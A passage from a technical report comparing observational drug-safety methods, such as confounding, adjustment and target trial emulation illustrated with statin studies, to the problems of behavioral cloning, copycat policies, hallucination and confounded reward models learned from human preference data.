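# What observational drug-safety methods teach about learning from logged human behavior

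## Learning from choices that were not randomized

Observational drug studies estimate the effects of medicines from records of ordinary care, in which doctors and patients decided who took what. Much of machine learning uses the same kind of data. Engineers train driving systems on recordings of human drivers, and chatbots on answers that people wrote and on people's votes between pairs of answers. All of these data are logged behavior, meaning records of what people chose and what they saw when choosing, collected without random assignment.

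Logged choices are hard to learn from because the reasons behind a choice can also affect its outcome. A doctor prescribes a drug because the patient looks ill, and the illness also affects how the patient fares, whatever the drug does. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a company that runs several language models and sends the harder queries to a larger one. Averaging the logged results may make the larger model look worse only because it got harder queries. Frauen and colleagues think developers underuse the statistical methods for analyzing such records. Drug-safety researchers depend on those methods, so their field is a reasonable place to learn what the methods can do and where they fail.

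### A drug study without a coin flip

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) uses statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, as a running example. A clinician knows a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status and has to decide whether to prescribe a statin. It would help to know how the drug would change this patient's chance of a stroke or heart attack, and what side effects it would cause.

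A randomized trial gets at this by letting chance decide who takes the statin. It estimates

τ = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where Y is the outcome (say, 1 for a heart attack and 0 for none), T is the treatment, E is an average, and do(T = 1) means that somebody set the treatment to "statin" for everyone. Since a coin flip knows nothing about the patients, the two groups differ only by luck in everything except the drug.

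In an observational study, researchers do not assign treatments at random. The Hong Kong study *Cardiovascular outcomes and safety associated with statin therapy for primary prevention* used electronic records from the city's Hospital Authority. For each month from January 2009 to December 2015, it included people aged 60 and over with type 2 diabetes and raised LDL cholesterol, and the records ran to the end of 2018. The study used target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for the trial they would want and imitate it with existing records. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, points out that records cover patients whom trials underrepresent and allow comparisons between two drugs where trials used a placebo. Observational studies are also needed for exposures that researchers cannot ethically randomize, such as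 tobacco.

When treatments are not randomized, confounding can distort their apparent effects. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even when neither affects the other. As an invented example, suppose half of all patients are frail. Frail patients have a 20% chance of a heart attack and robust ones 5%, and the drug has no effect. Doctors prescribe it to 80% of the frail and 20% of the robust. Heart attacks then occur in 17% of treated patients and 8% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to double the risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome.

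The standard repair is adjustment. If Z stands for a set of variables that contains all the confounders, then

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E[ E[Y | t, Z] ]

The formula takes the average outcome among people who got treatment t within each kind of patient, then averages those figures in proportion to how common each kind is in the whole population. In the invented example, this correctly gives 12.5% both with and without the drug. But the formula needs Z to be complete, and Weisenthal stresses that the data alone cannot verify this. If the records omit socioeconomic status, for example, the estimate is wrong and the error can't be detected from the records.

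Bias can also make a drug look better than it is. People who take preventive medicine may be healthier to begin with, or look after themselves in other ways, and epidemiologists call the resulting distortion healthy-user bias. It was a concern for years in the evidence on statins for older people. The narrative review *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in adults aged 75 years and older* describes a pooled analysis by Awad and colleagues of observational studies with more than 800,000 participants. Among people aged 65 and over, those who took statins for primary prevention had a 14% lower death rate than non-users. The review also describes a Catalan cohort in which Ramos and colleagues found no such benefit among people aged 75 and over without diabetes.

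The observational studies had given conflicting results despite their size. A randomized trial, STAREE, then tested atorvastatin in nearly 10,000 adults without known cardiovascular disease (Reshef, *Should adults over 70 take statins?*, 2026). Those on the drug had a 30% lower risk of a primary cardiovascular event over a median of 5.9 years (The Medical Letter, *In Brief*, 2026). So atorvastatin does prevent cardiovascular events in healthy people aged 70 and over.

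### Diagrams, interventions and overlap

Researchers write down their assumptions about such a problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the invented example, one arrow runs from frailty to the drug, another from frailty to heart attacks, and a third from the drug to heart attacks, whose strength researchers want to estimate. The drug and heart attacks can therefore be associated because the drug affects the risk of heart attack and because frailty influences both. Adjusting for frailty removes the part of the association that frailty creates.

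The notation do(s) means setting a variable to the value s, rather than observing that it has that value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer on a working machine reliably indicates the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces its needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change. With x for the reading and y for the pressure, p(y | x) depends heavily on x, while p(y | do(x)) equals p(y). On a causal diagram, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable it sets, because the variable's previous causes no longer affect its value. Assigning a drug by coin flip in a trial therefore deletes the arrow from frailty to the drug.

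Adjustment also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every option being compared must have some chance of occurring in every kind of case. Doctors have no reason to prescribe statins to people at very low risk, so the records contain few treated people in that group to compare with the untreated. *Effectiveness of Statins for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, an observational study of low- and medium-risk men, ran into this problem. Guidelines make it worse. If every doctor follows the same risk cutoff, treatment hardly varies on either side of it, and more records of the same sort will not help.

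### How machines learn from human choices

A policy is a rule that takes in a situation and gives out an action. The plainest way to get one from logged behavior is behavioral cloning: training the policy, by supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded state. The idea goes back at least to Widrow and Smith in 1964, according to de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. When the actions are discrete, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

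L(π) = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the recorded state in example i, aᵢ is what the expert did, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. A policy that gave 90% to the expert's actual choice adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gave it 10% adds about 2.3. With enough data the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the log. If doctors prescribed a statin to 70% of the patients whose records look like s, the ideal clone prescribes with probability 0.7. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, engineers often use squared error in place of cross-entropy, and the ideal clone then produces the expert's average action.

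Cloning suffers from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. The training data came from the expert's driving, but when the clone drives, its own actions determine what it sees. If it drifts slightly toward the edge of the road, it soon faces views that no careful driver recorded.

Chatbots go through a version of the same training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows a language model's initial training on text into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning is in effect behavioral cloning, with a prompt as the state and a written answer as the action. Preference fine-tuning uses human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose answers a program can check, so it depends much less on what people chose.

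Preference fine-tuning usually involves a reward model, which is a model trained on human comparisons to score responses and then used to train another model. People see a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and pick one. The standard assumption, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

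Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing

L(r) = −Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the response that won and y⁻ the one that lost. Only differences count. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the fit unchanged, so the data cannot fix a score's absolute level.

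Neither loss accounts for why the person made the choice, so a feature that is only correlated with the choice lowers the loss just as well as one that caused it.

### What the expert does, would do, and should do

Suppose a hospital's log holds, for each patient, the recorded state s, the clinician's action a and the later outcome Y. Three questions about it sound alike and have different answers:

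- p(a | s): what does the expert do in states like this one?
- p(a | do(s)): what would the expert do if somebody set the state to s?
- E[Y | do(a), s]: how well would things turn out, on average, if somebody took action a in state s?

Behavioral cloning estimates p(a | s), which can differ from p(a | do(s)). Suppose the clinic's doctors order a liver test whenever they are about to start a statin, and the record includes the order. The test then predicts the prescription very well, but if a clerk ordered it for a patient picked at random, that would not cause a prescription. A policy that relies on the test shows causal confusion, which means it relies on something that accompanies the human's choice but did not cause it. In de Haan and colleagues' best-known case, a cloned driver brakes because the dashboard's brake light is on.

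Hidden causes can create the same gap. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a quadcopter pilot demonstrating straight flight on a windy day. The wind pushes the aircraft off its line and keeps pushing its heading, so position and heading are correlated in the log for reasons unrelated to the pilot's intentions. A clone may learn to swerve further left whenever it is already on the left. The engineer wants the heading the pilot would choose if placed at that position, which is p(a | do(s)). This equals p(a | s) when no hidden cause affects both state and action and the recorded state contains no traces of the action itself. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) proposes making p(a | do(s)) the explicit target, an approach it calls causal behavioral cloning and lists as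 a topic for future research.

Predicting perfectly what an expert would do doesn't show whether the expert is right. Weisenthal argues that the objective in imitation has no term for the patient's utility. If doctors prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a perfect clone will do the same, however many of the patients go on to have strokes. More data cannot change this. If doctors behaved identically in a world where statins save lives and a world where they do nothing, the records of states and actions would be the same in both, so cloning would produce the same policy.

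Weisenthal applies the point to a language model trained on medical notes to write the treatment plan from the rest of the note. Such a model would use medical vocabulary impressively and might cite evidence, because the notes do, but it would still be predicting what clinicians write. Adding human preferences introduces a different utility, the user's satisfaction with the answer. If those preferences came from a community keen on diet and exercise, the model would probably favor them over statins, even though neither treatment had become more or less likely to work.

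A model that imitates doctors who follow the evidence can still get some of the benefit of clinical trials without seeing any outcomes, because those doctors act on trial results. Weisenthal acknowledges this and adds that straying far from standard practice can also be dangerous. One compromise is to maximize expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the imitated policy, and chatbot training uses an objective of similar form. Imitation may well be a good policy where the experts are good, but imitation alone provides no way to check whether they are.

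So the outcome has to come into the training data, and with it the confounding from the drug study comes back. Learning a policy that maximizes reward from a fixed log, without acting in the world, goes by the name of offline reinforcement learning. One common way to judge a candidate policy π is to reweight the log:

value of π = average of [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ] × Y

Here π₀ is the policy that the doctors were following. The formula gives more weight to cases in which they did what π favors, and less to the rest. In a trial with a fair coin, π₀ is always one half, but in a hospital it has to be estimated. Where doctors almost never took some action, π₀ is close to zero, and a few unusual cases can dominate the result. The formula therefore depends on the overlap condition, and it also assumes that s includes every confounder.

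Schulte and Poupart give a small sports example of what happens when the log omits something that influenced the choice. A player close to the goal shoots only when uninjured. Half of all players are uninjured, and these players score with half their shots. Injured players never score. A coach who cannot see injuries finds in the log that half of the shots from close range go in. If the coach then orders everyone close to the goal to shoot, the success rate is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, which is half the rate the coach inferred from the log, even though the log was accurate.

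The gap disappears when the learner sees everything that the decision-maker saw. This is true for records of Go, where the whole board is visible, and for a system that learns from its own trial and error, since it has access to the causes of its own actions. Offline learning is hard when the log omits things that the decision-makers knew, as hospital records often do.

### Which variable plays which part

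To apply a drug-safety method to learning from logged behavior, we have to decide what corresponds to the drug and what to the patient's health. These choices depend on the kind of learning.

| Setting | Treatment | Outcome | Example of a hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug study | the drug | the patient's health | frailty that the record omits |
| Imitation | a feature of the input | the expert's action | wind that affects both position and heading |
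| Preference learning | the response | the label | the expertise of a user who writes the prompt and then picks the answer |
| Offline reinforcement learning | the action | the return (total reward) | an injury that the coach cannot see |

Some of these assignments are debatable. In preference learning, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar count both the prompt and the two responses as the treatment, whereas Frauen and colleagues consider the prompt to be context to adjust for. The table lists only the response as the treatment because that is the part a developer can change.

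Every lesson this report later applies from medicine to machine learning depends on this table. The drug-study row does not carry over directly to imitation, even though both can involve a doctor and a prescription. The prescription is the treatment in a drug study, but for a model trained to imitate the doctor it is the outcome, and the treatment is whatever in the record might have influenced the doctor to write it. Unrecorded frailty therefore biases an estimate of what the drug does to patients, but an imitation model trained on the same records may still predict prescriptions quite accurately. To compare two drugs, a researcher needs similar patients who got different prescriptions, whereas learning whether a lab value influenced the doctor requires similar records in which that value differs.

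## How a cloned policy learns the wrong reasons for an action

The features that best predict an expert's action are not always the ones the expert used. Sometimes the expert acted on a fact that the log omits, and the clone relies on logged features that tend to accompany it. This is close to confounding by indication in a drug study. In other cases the log contains traces of what the expert was already doing. These traces predict the next action very well because people mostly carry on with what they are doing, but they are effects of the expert's behavior, not reasons for it. Epidemiologists call the mistake of treating an effect as a cause reverse causation. For example, quitting smoking can look dangerous if people quit because they already feel ill.

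### When the log omits what the expert knew

In an invented clinic, half of the patients have a certain illness, U. The doctor can always tell who is ill, perhaps from talking to them, and treats exactly those patients. The log omits the illness but includes a sign S that the doctor never looks at, such as an alert from a bedside sensor. S appears in 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the well ones.

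Of every 100 patients, 50 are ill and 40 of those show the sign. Another 10 show it among the 50 who are well. The log therefore has 50 patients with the sign, and the doctor treated 40 of them:

p(treat | S = 1) = 40/50 = 0.8

Now suppose somebody switches the alert on for every patient. That makes nobody ill, and the doctor goes on treating the ill half:

p(treat | do(S = 1)) = 0.5

The two numbers differ because the illness causes both the sign and the treatment, which distorts the estimate of how the sign affects the doctor's treatment decision.

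A clone that sees only the alert, S, and always takes the likelier action treats every patient who has an alert. It agrees with the doctor on 80 patients in 100, both in the original records and in a test on new records from the same clinic. It wrongly treats 10 of the 50 well patients, or 20%. Then the clinic buys a more sensitive sensor, and the alert goes off for 80% of the well patients as well as 80% of the ill ones. The doctor never used the alert, so the doctor's decisions don't change, but the clone now wrongly treats 40 of the 50 well patients, or 80%, and agrees with the doctor on only 50 patients in 100.

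Ignoring the sign from the start would have made the clone worse, because with the old sensor the sign was real evidence of illness. A policy that matched p(treat | do(S)) would treat half of all patients at random, and so would wrongly treat half of the healthy patients, which is much worse than 20%. But the sign's usefulness as evidence depended on the sensor, and this can't be learned from the log.

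The missing fact is often ordinary background knowledge. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who has heard the weather forecast and slows down for ice that isn't visible in the car's observations. A clone of that driver doesn't have the forecast, so it can't adapt in the same way.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Hidden knowledge causes further errors when a policy acts repeatedly and takes its own past actions as input. In the driver's log, high speed is good evidence of a dry road, because the driver knew the forecast and would have slowed down for ice. The clone chooses its speed without the forecast, so that speed is not evidence of a dry road. If the clone treats it as evidence anyway, it will infer from driving fast that the road is dry, and keep driving fast.

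Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one, so in the log every opened box contains a prize. A clone that doesn't know has to pick at random. The model it learned from the log nevertheless gives

P(prize | box opened) = 1

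for either box, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever one it opens. The correct figure is P(prize | do(open box)) = ½. To get it, the clone has to treat its own choice as an intervention, which deletes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. Having picked a box at random, it then knows no more about the prize than it did before. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary confounding in observational data, although a hidden common cause is at work in both.

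Their other example is a game with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the good machine and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. The clone sees past plays and payouts but starts without knowing which machine is good. Suppose that it happens to try machine 3 and wins nothing. In the log, an expert's choice of machine 3 was strong evidence in that machine's favor. If the clone counts its own play as the same sort of evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the good one comes to

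(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

Each of the other four gets 1/6, so machine 3 is still the favorite after losing. If the clone counts only the payout, the probability is

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

and the clone moves on. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Two of the three runs that counted the clone's own plays as evidence settled on a wrong machine. All three runs of the corrected version ended up mostly on the right one.

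The error is harder to correct from a log alone. Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme in which the clone acts and the expert, who knows the hidden fact, then says what the right action would have been. With a fixed log, if the clone chooses an action other than the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to another record that begins with the clone's action doesn't help, because that record may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Even a log containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

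Vuorio and colleagues found some exceptions. The log is enough if each demonstration is so long and varied that every combination of state and action keeps coming up. Otherwise, a learner that can explore the environment may work out the hidden fact from how the environment responds (a car can detect ice from how it slides) and then label the expert's records accordingly. This works only if the hidden fact affected what happened in those records. The delusion also matters little when the observations reveal the hidden fact.

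### Hallucination as imitation of people who knew

When a chatbot talks to a user, its words are actions and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food bot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying that there are tacos. The bot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers again. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu, so the sentence is decent evidence about the food when it appears in human text, but not when the bot produced it by guessing.

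Gao's post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, written when GPT-3 was current, applies the idea to hallucination, in which a language model states falsehoods as fact. The hidden variable here is what the human writers knew. As an invented example, suppose the training data contain many questions about when village churches were built, and every writer knew the answer and gave the year. The model is then asked about a church it has no information on, and ten years are equally plausible given its training. Its expected cross-entropy loss is lowest, at about 2.3 per question, if it gives each of those years a probability of 10%. Putting half of the probability on "I don't know" would raise the loss to about 3.0, because no writer ever gave that answer. So the trained model names a year without hedging and is right one time in ten.

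According to the post, the clone in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as a person who had observed it. It also asks for help too rarely, because it asks as often as the better-informed human did. Developers could in principle supply everything the human knew, but nothing alerts them if they forget something. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators will collect information it doesn't need and then make the same poor decision they made. Differences in skill can also cause errors. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a clone that is bad at arithmetic will seldom use one either.

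Experiments with language models fit this account fairly well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on generated biographies of 64,000 invented people, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. The models predicted wrong attributes for these new people with high confidence. They were still less confident than with people from the training data, so their probabilities partly indicate what they haven't learned, even though training does not teach them to report this.

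Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts comes closer to testing the mechanism, because it makes a model imitate writers who know things it does not. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn such facts slowly and, once they have, may hallucinate more about facts they had already acquired. This is not quite what Gao's argument predicts, since the argument is about assertions on matters the model never knew. Damage to old knowledge could simply mean that new facts interfere with old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures how long a model takes to learn unknown facts and how much hallucination this induces. It uses self-distillation, which also trains the model to match a snapshot of itself from early in the fine-tuning. A more direct test of Gao's claim would vary what the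 writers knew while keeping the questions the same.

Gao expects reinforcement learning to help, because a policy that is consistently overconfident earns less reward. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2022 finding that training with human feedback made models more truthful on several evaluations. But the reward has to be right, and a faulty one causes its own problems. Better calibration may not be enough either. The same paper cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a calibrated model must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain classes of facts. The model in the church example is perfectly calibrated in one sense, since each year to which it assigns a 10% chance is right 10% of the time, but it never puts that uncertainty into words.

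### The brake light

A clone can also go wrong when the log omits nothing important but includes too much. De Haan and colleagues (2019) imagine two driving policies with the same architecture, trained on the same demonstrations. One sees the whole view from the driver's seat, and the other sees that view with the dashboard masked out. Both have a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first relies on the dashboard's brake light.

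The experiments used five standard control tasks to produce the effect: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no added symbol.

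All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original clones approached the expert's reward. The confounded clones needed many more demonstrations to approach it, or never did. In Pong, the confounded clone predicted the expert's actions better than the original clone did but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues altered those tasks on purpose, but they also reprinted results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Only some of Wang's policies received the car's recent positions as input.

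| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the human driver. A developer who compared these policies only on recorded data would have picked the one that crashed about twice as often.

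Causal discovery algorithms can fail to find the misleading variable in a log. They look for variables that still carry information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where the expert's action had two true causes and one nuisance variable, the previous action. Before accounting for the previous state and action, the true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Afterwards, the true causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, less than the nuisance variable's 0.027. Almost no information remained because the previous state and action fully determine MountainCar's current state. Once they are known, the current state adds nothing new, even though the expert is looking at it. Many real tasks have parts that behave this way.

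Their own remedy trains a single network that can act as many different policies. A mask G has one bit for each input variable, and the network sees only the variables whose bit is 1, along with the mask itself:

π_G(x) = f( [x ⊙ G, G] )

where ⊙ multiplies the inputs by the bits one by one. During training the masks are random, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the inputs. With n variables there are 2ⁿ masks, and one of them keeps the true causes and drops the rest. De Haan and colleagues offer two ways to look for it:

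- In expert-query mode, the method collects states by running the masked policies, picks those on which the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. Masks whose policies match the answers get a higher score.
- In policy-execution mode, the method lets policies with different masks perform the task and scores each mask by the total reward it earns.

Even thirty variables allow about a billion masks, which is too many to test one by one. The method instead assumes that each variable raises or lowers a mask's score by a fixed amount, and it estimates those amounts by linear regression.

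On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution found the right variables within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that learns by acting in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries also worked on these two tasks and needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which keeps asking the expert about the states the clone reaches. On the Atari games, expert queries were ineffective and policy execution did better. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution matched clones trained without the extra symbol.

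The method also needs inputs that keep causes separate from nuisance variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar variables together with a random rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Both modes also need more than the log, either an expert who will answer queries or an environment where it's safe to try bad policies.

### Copycat policies

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input by hand. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that a policy can often infer the previous action without this step. Engineers often give a policy several recent camera frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, but two successive frames also show what the driver has just done.

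Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 50 frames, then drives for another 50 after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action gets 99 of these 100 frames right, missing only the one in which the driver moves off. When the same policy controls the car and has just braked at the light, it keeps braking and never moves off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover the last action from its input.

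To detect copycats, clones that rely too heavily on past actions, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. The squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone on Hopper, and 0.69 and 0.02 on a simulated humanoid. The clone also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on tasks where it was more repetitive relative to the expert. Some clones of a running robot never started moving, which resembles what driving researchers call the inertia problem.

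This check takes little effort because it doesn't need an expert or a reward. But it does require running the clone, because the fault barely shows when the clone is tested on the expert's data.

Wen and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only demonstrations. They split the policy into an encoder, which summarizes the recent frames, and a decoder, which chooses the action. They train a third network to predict the previous action from the summary, and they train the encoder to make that prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the decoder needs, because the previous action and the correct next action have a lot in common. They therefore give the third network the correct next action as well, so that the encoder is not rewarded for removing what the two share. This improved performance across their tasks and avoids the search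 through masks, but it works without new data only because Wen and colleagues already knew which variable was the nuisance.

### Is it only covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, think the causal explanation is a misdiagnosis. They argue that the supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is the previous state and action, both of which are recorded, so plain cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent that policy. They blame the failures on covariate shift, a change in how common different inputs are while the right response to each input stays the same.

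They argue that a clone makes a few errors, clustered at moments such as when a light turns green, and that each error changes what the clone sees next. If the clone errs at a rate of ε over T steps, the total number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε, compared with Tε for a learner that can recover from its mistakes. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes instead of one.

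Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes by difficulty. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, enough data will fix the clone's errors. If it can't, and the clone will reach states the expert never visited, the developer has to ask the expert what to do there. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the model is imperfect but the expert visited every relevant state at least occasionally, so a simulator can substitute for asking the expert again. The developer runs the clone in the simulator to see which states it reaches, then retrains on the old demonstrations with more weight on those states.

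Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven common benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations each. On Hopper the clone scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554, on HalfCheetah 4,605 against 4,487, and on Ant, the worst case, 3,353 against 4,186. But these are the standard tasks with no previous action added, and de Haan and colleagues had also found that cloning works on them. More relevantly, Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan's group, had found cloning weak. They used stronger optimization and different kinds of model, and they report that cloning did reasonably well.

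Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the brake light. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver starts braking while the light is still off, and the log has about one such frame per stop. With enough of these frames, a flexible model can learn that the pedestrian matters and the light does not. This fits the finding that some confounded clones caught up when they had many more demonstrations. If the log had no such frames, more data of the same kind would never help. Spencer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the data cover every situation, which is the overlap condition from drug studies. The clone does rely on an effect of braking, but this error persists because the frames that would correct it are scarce.

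The diagnosis of covariate shift doesn't strictly fit the clinic, because the right response to the same input changes. Before the new sensor arrived, the doctor treated 80% of the patients who had the sign. Afterwards, half of the patients with the sign were well, so the doctor treated only 50% of them. Giving extra weight to logged patients with the sign won't help, because the treatment rate among them stays at 80%.

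Spencer and colleagues still call the effect of an unobserved confounder covariate shift, but they agree that it would lead to poor performance even with infinite data. Vuorio and colleagues later came close to testing this on the game with five slot machines. They drew new expert data for every training update, so the clone could not run short of examples, and gave it a memory of past play. Over ten training runs, the clone closely matched the policy that theory predicts for a learner that takes its own actions as evidence. It did not converge to the expert's policy within games of 100 rounds. Another version first learned from random play how the machines pay out, then used this to infer which machine was good, and it approached the expert's policy. The game is a toy problem, but the results rule out a shortage of data as the explanation for the clone's failure.

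A developer with a failing clone therefore needs to find out whether the expert knew something that is missing from the policy's input. If not, more varied data, a better model or a simulator may be enough. If so, these will not be enough, and the developer needs the missing information or some way to infer it.

### Recording the expert's reasons

Some recent methods collect evidence about why the expert acted, along with the actions. A drug study gets similar evidence when the prescription form has a line for the diagnosis.

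In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They turned each person's gaze into a map of the parts of the image that mattered. Training penalizes the policy when the activity in its image network doesn't match that map. The finished policy runs without an eye tracker.

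This raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 13.0% on the ordinary games and by 27.1% on versions with the previous action printed on the screen. In the driving simulator, the driving score improved by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

Results for individual games varied a good deal around these averages. In Qbert, printing the previous action on the screen cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597. Gaze training raised it to 5,840, recovering less than half of the loss. In RoadRunner, gaze training made no difference. A rival method called OREO, which hides random objects during training and needs no gaze data, also gained 13.0% on the ordinary games, but only 11.3% on the altered ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method isn't designed for copycat behavior. Gaze only identifies a place in the image, and a policy can attend to the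 right place and still repeat its previous action.

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people point out what matters while they teach a robot arm. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and says things like "pick up the cup". From this, the software learns to track the marked positions and blacks out everything else in the training images. A second network then learns to extract the same information from ordinary images, so the robot later needs no markers or instructions.

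In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table during the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, the CIVIL robot almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CIVIL because its image network also trained on extra pictures of the block in random positions, labeled with the block's location. The network had therefore probably seen the block near the middle of the table before the test.

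A small user study gives a better idea of the extra effort involved, because the markers and instructions had to fit into the same teaching time. Ten participants had five minutes for each method. They gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained on seven minutes' worth of the pooled data for each method. The robot put a cup under a coffee machine in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with plain cloning. The tests covered only nine arrangements over three training runs, and eight of the participants had dealt with robots before. Still, knowing what the teacher was attending to seems worth giving up a couple of demonstrations.

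Gaze and markers can only identify reasons that are in front of the camera. They would help with the bowl that always happened to stand next to the cup and with the light on the dashboard, but not with the driver who had heard the forecast or the doctor who learned of the illness by talking to the patient.

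## How human preference data confound reward models

A set of human preferences looks more like an experiment than a driver's log does, because the developer generates the responses and can randomly choose which two a person compares. But people often judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, and some features of responses nearly always occur together. Either problem can lead a reward model to score the wrong thing.

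### The label as an outcome

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, as mentioned earlier, count the prompt and its two responses, (x, y, y′), as the treatment. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the person prefers y and 0 if not. Write L(x, y, y′) for the label that a person would give if somebody showed them that prompt and those responses. The developer wants its average over everyone, while the log contains only the labels of people who happened to see that combination. The two agree, so that

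P( L(x, y, y′) = 1 ) = P( L = 1 | x, y, y′ )

if three assumptions hold: consistency, no unobserved confounding, and overlap.

Consistency means that the recorded label is the one this person would give to this prompt and these responses, regardless of other circumstances. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that preference labels meet this condition. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Annotators who compared chatbot responses missed such swaps too. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change on the usual metrics.

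Annotators' working conditions may also affect preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that most annotators are paid workers in managed production systems, and proposes that changes in their state alter what they reward. It treats this as a plausible distortion that developers could test for. Tiredness would add noise to the ratings, but it would become a confounder if tired annotators also tended to get a particular kind of prompt, such as long ones left for the end of a shift.

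The assumption of no unobserved confounding is that nothing missing from the log affects both what a person sees and how that person votes.

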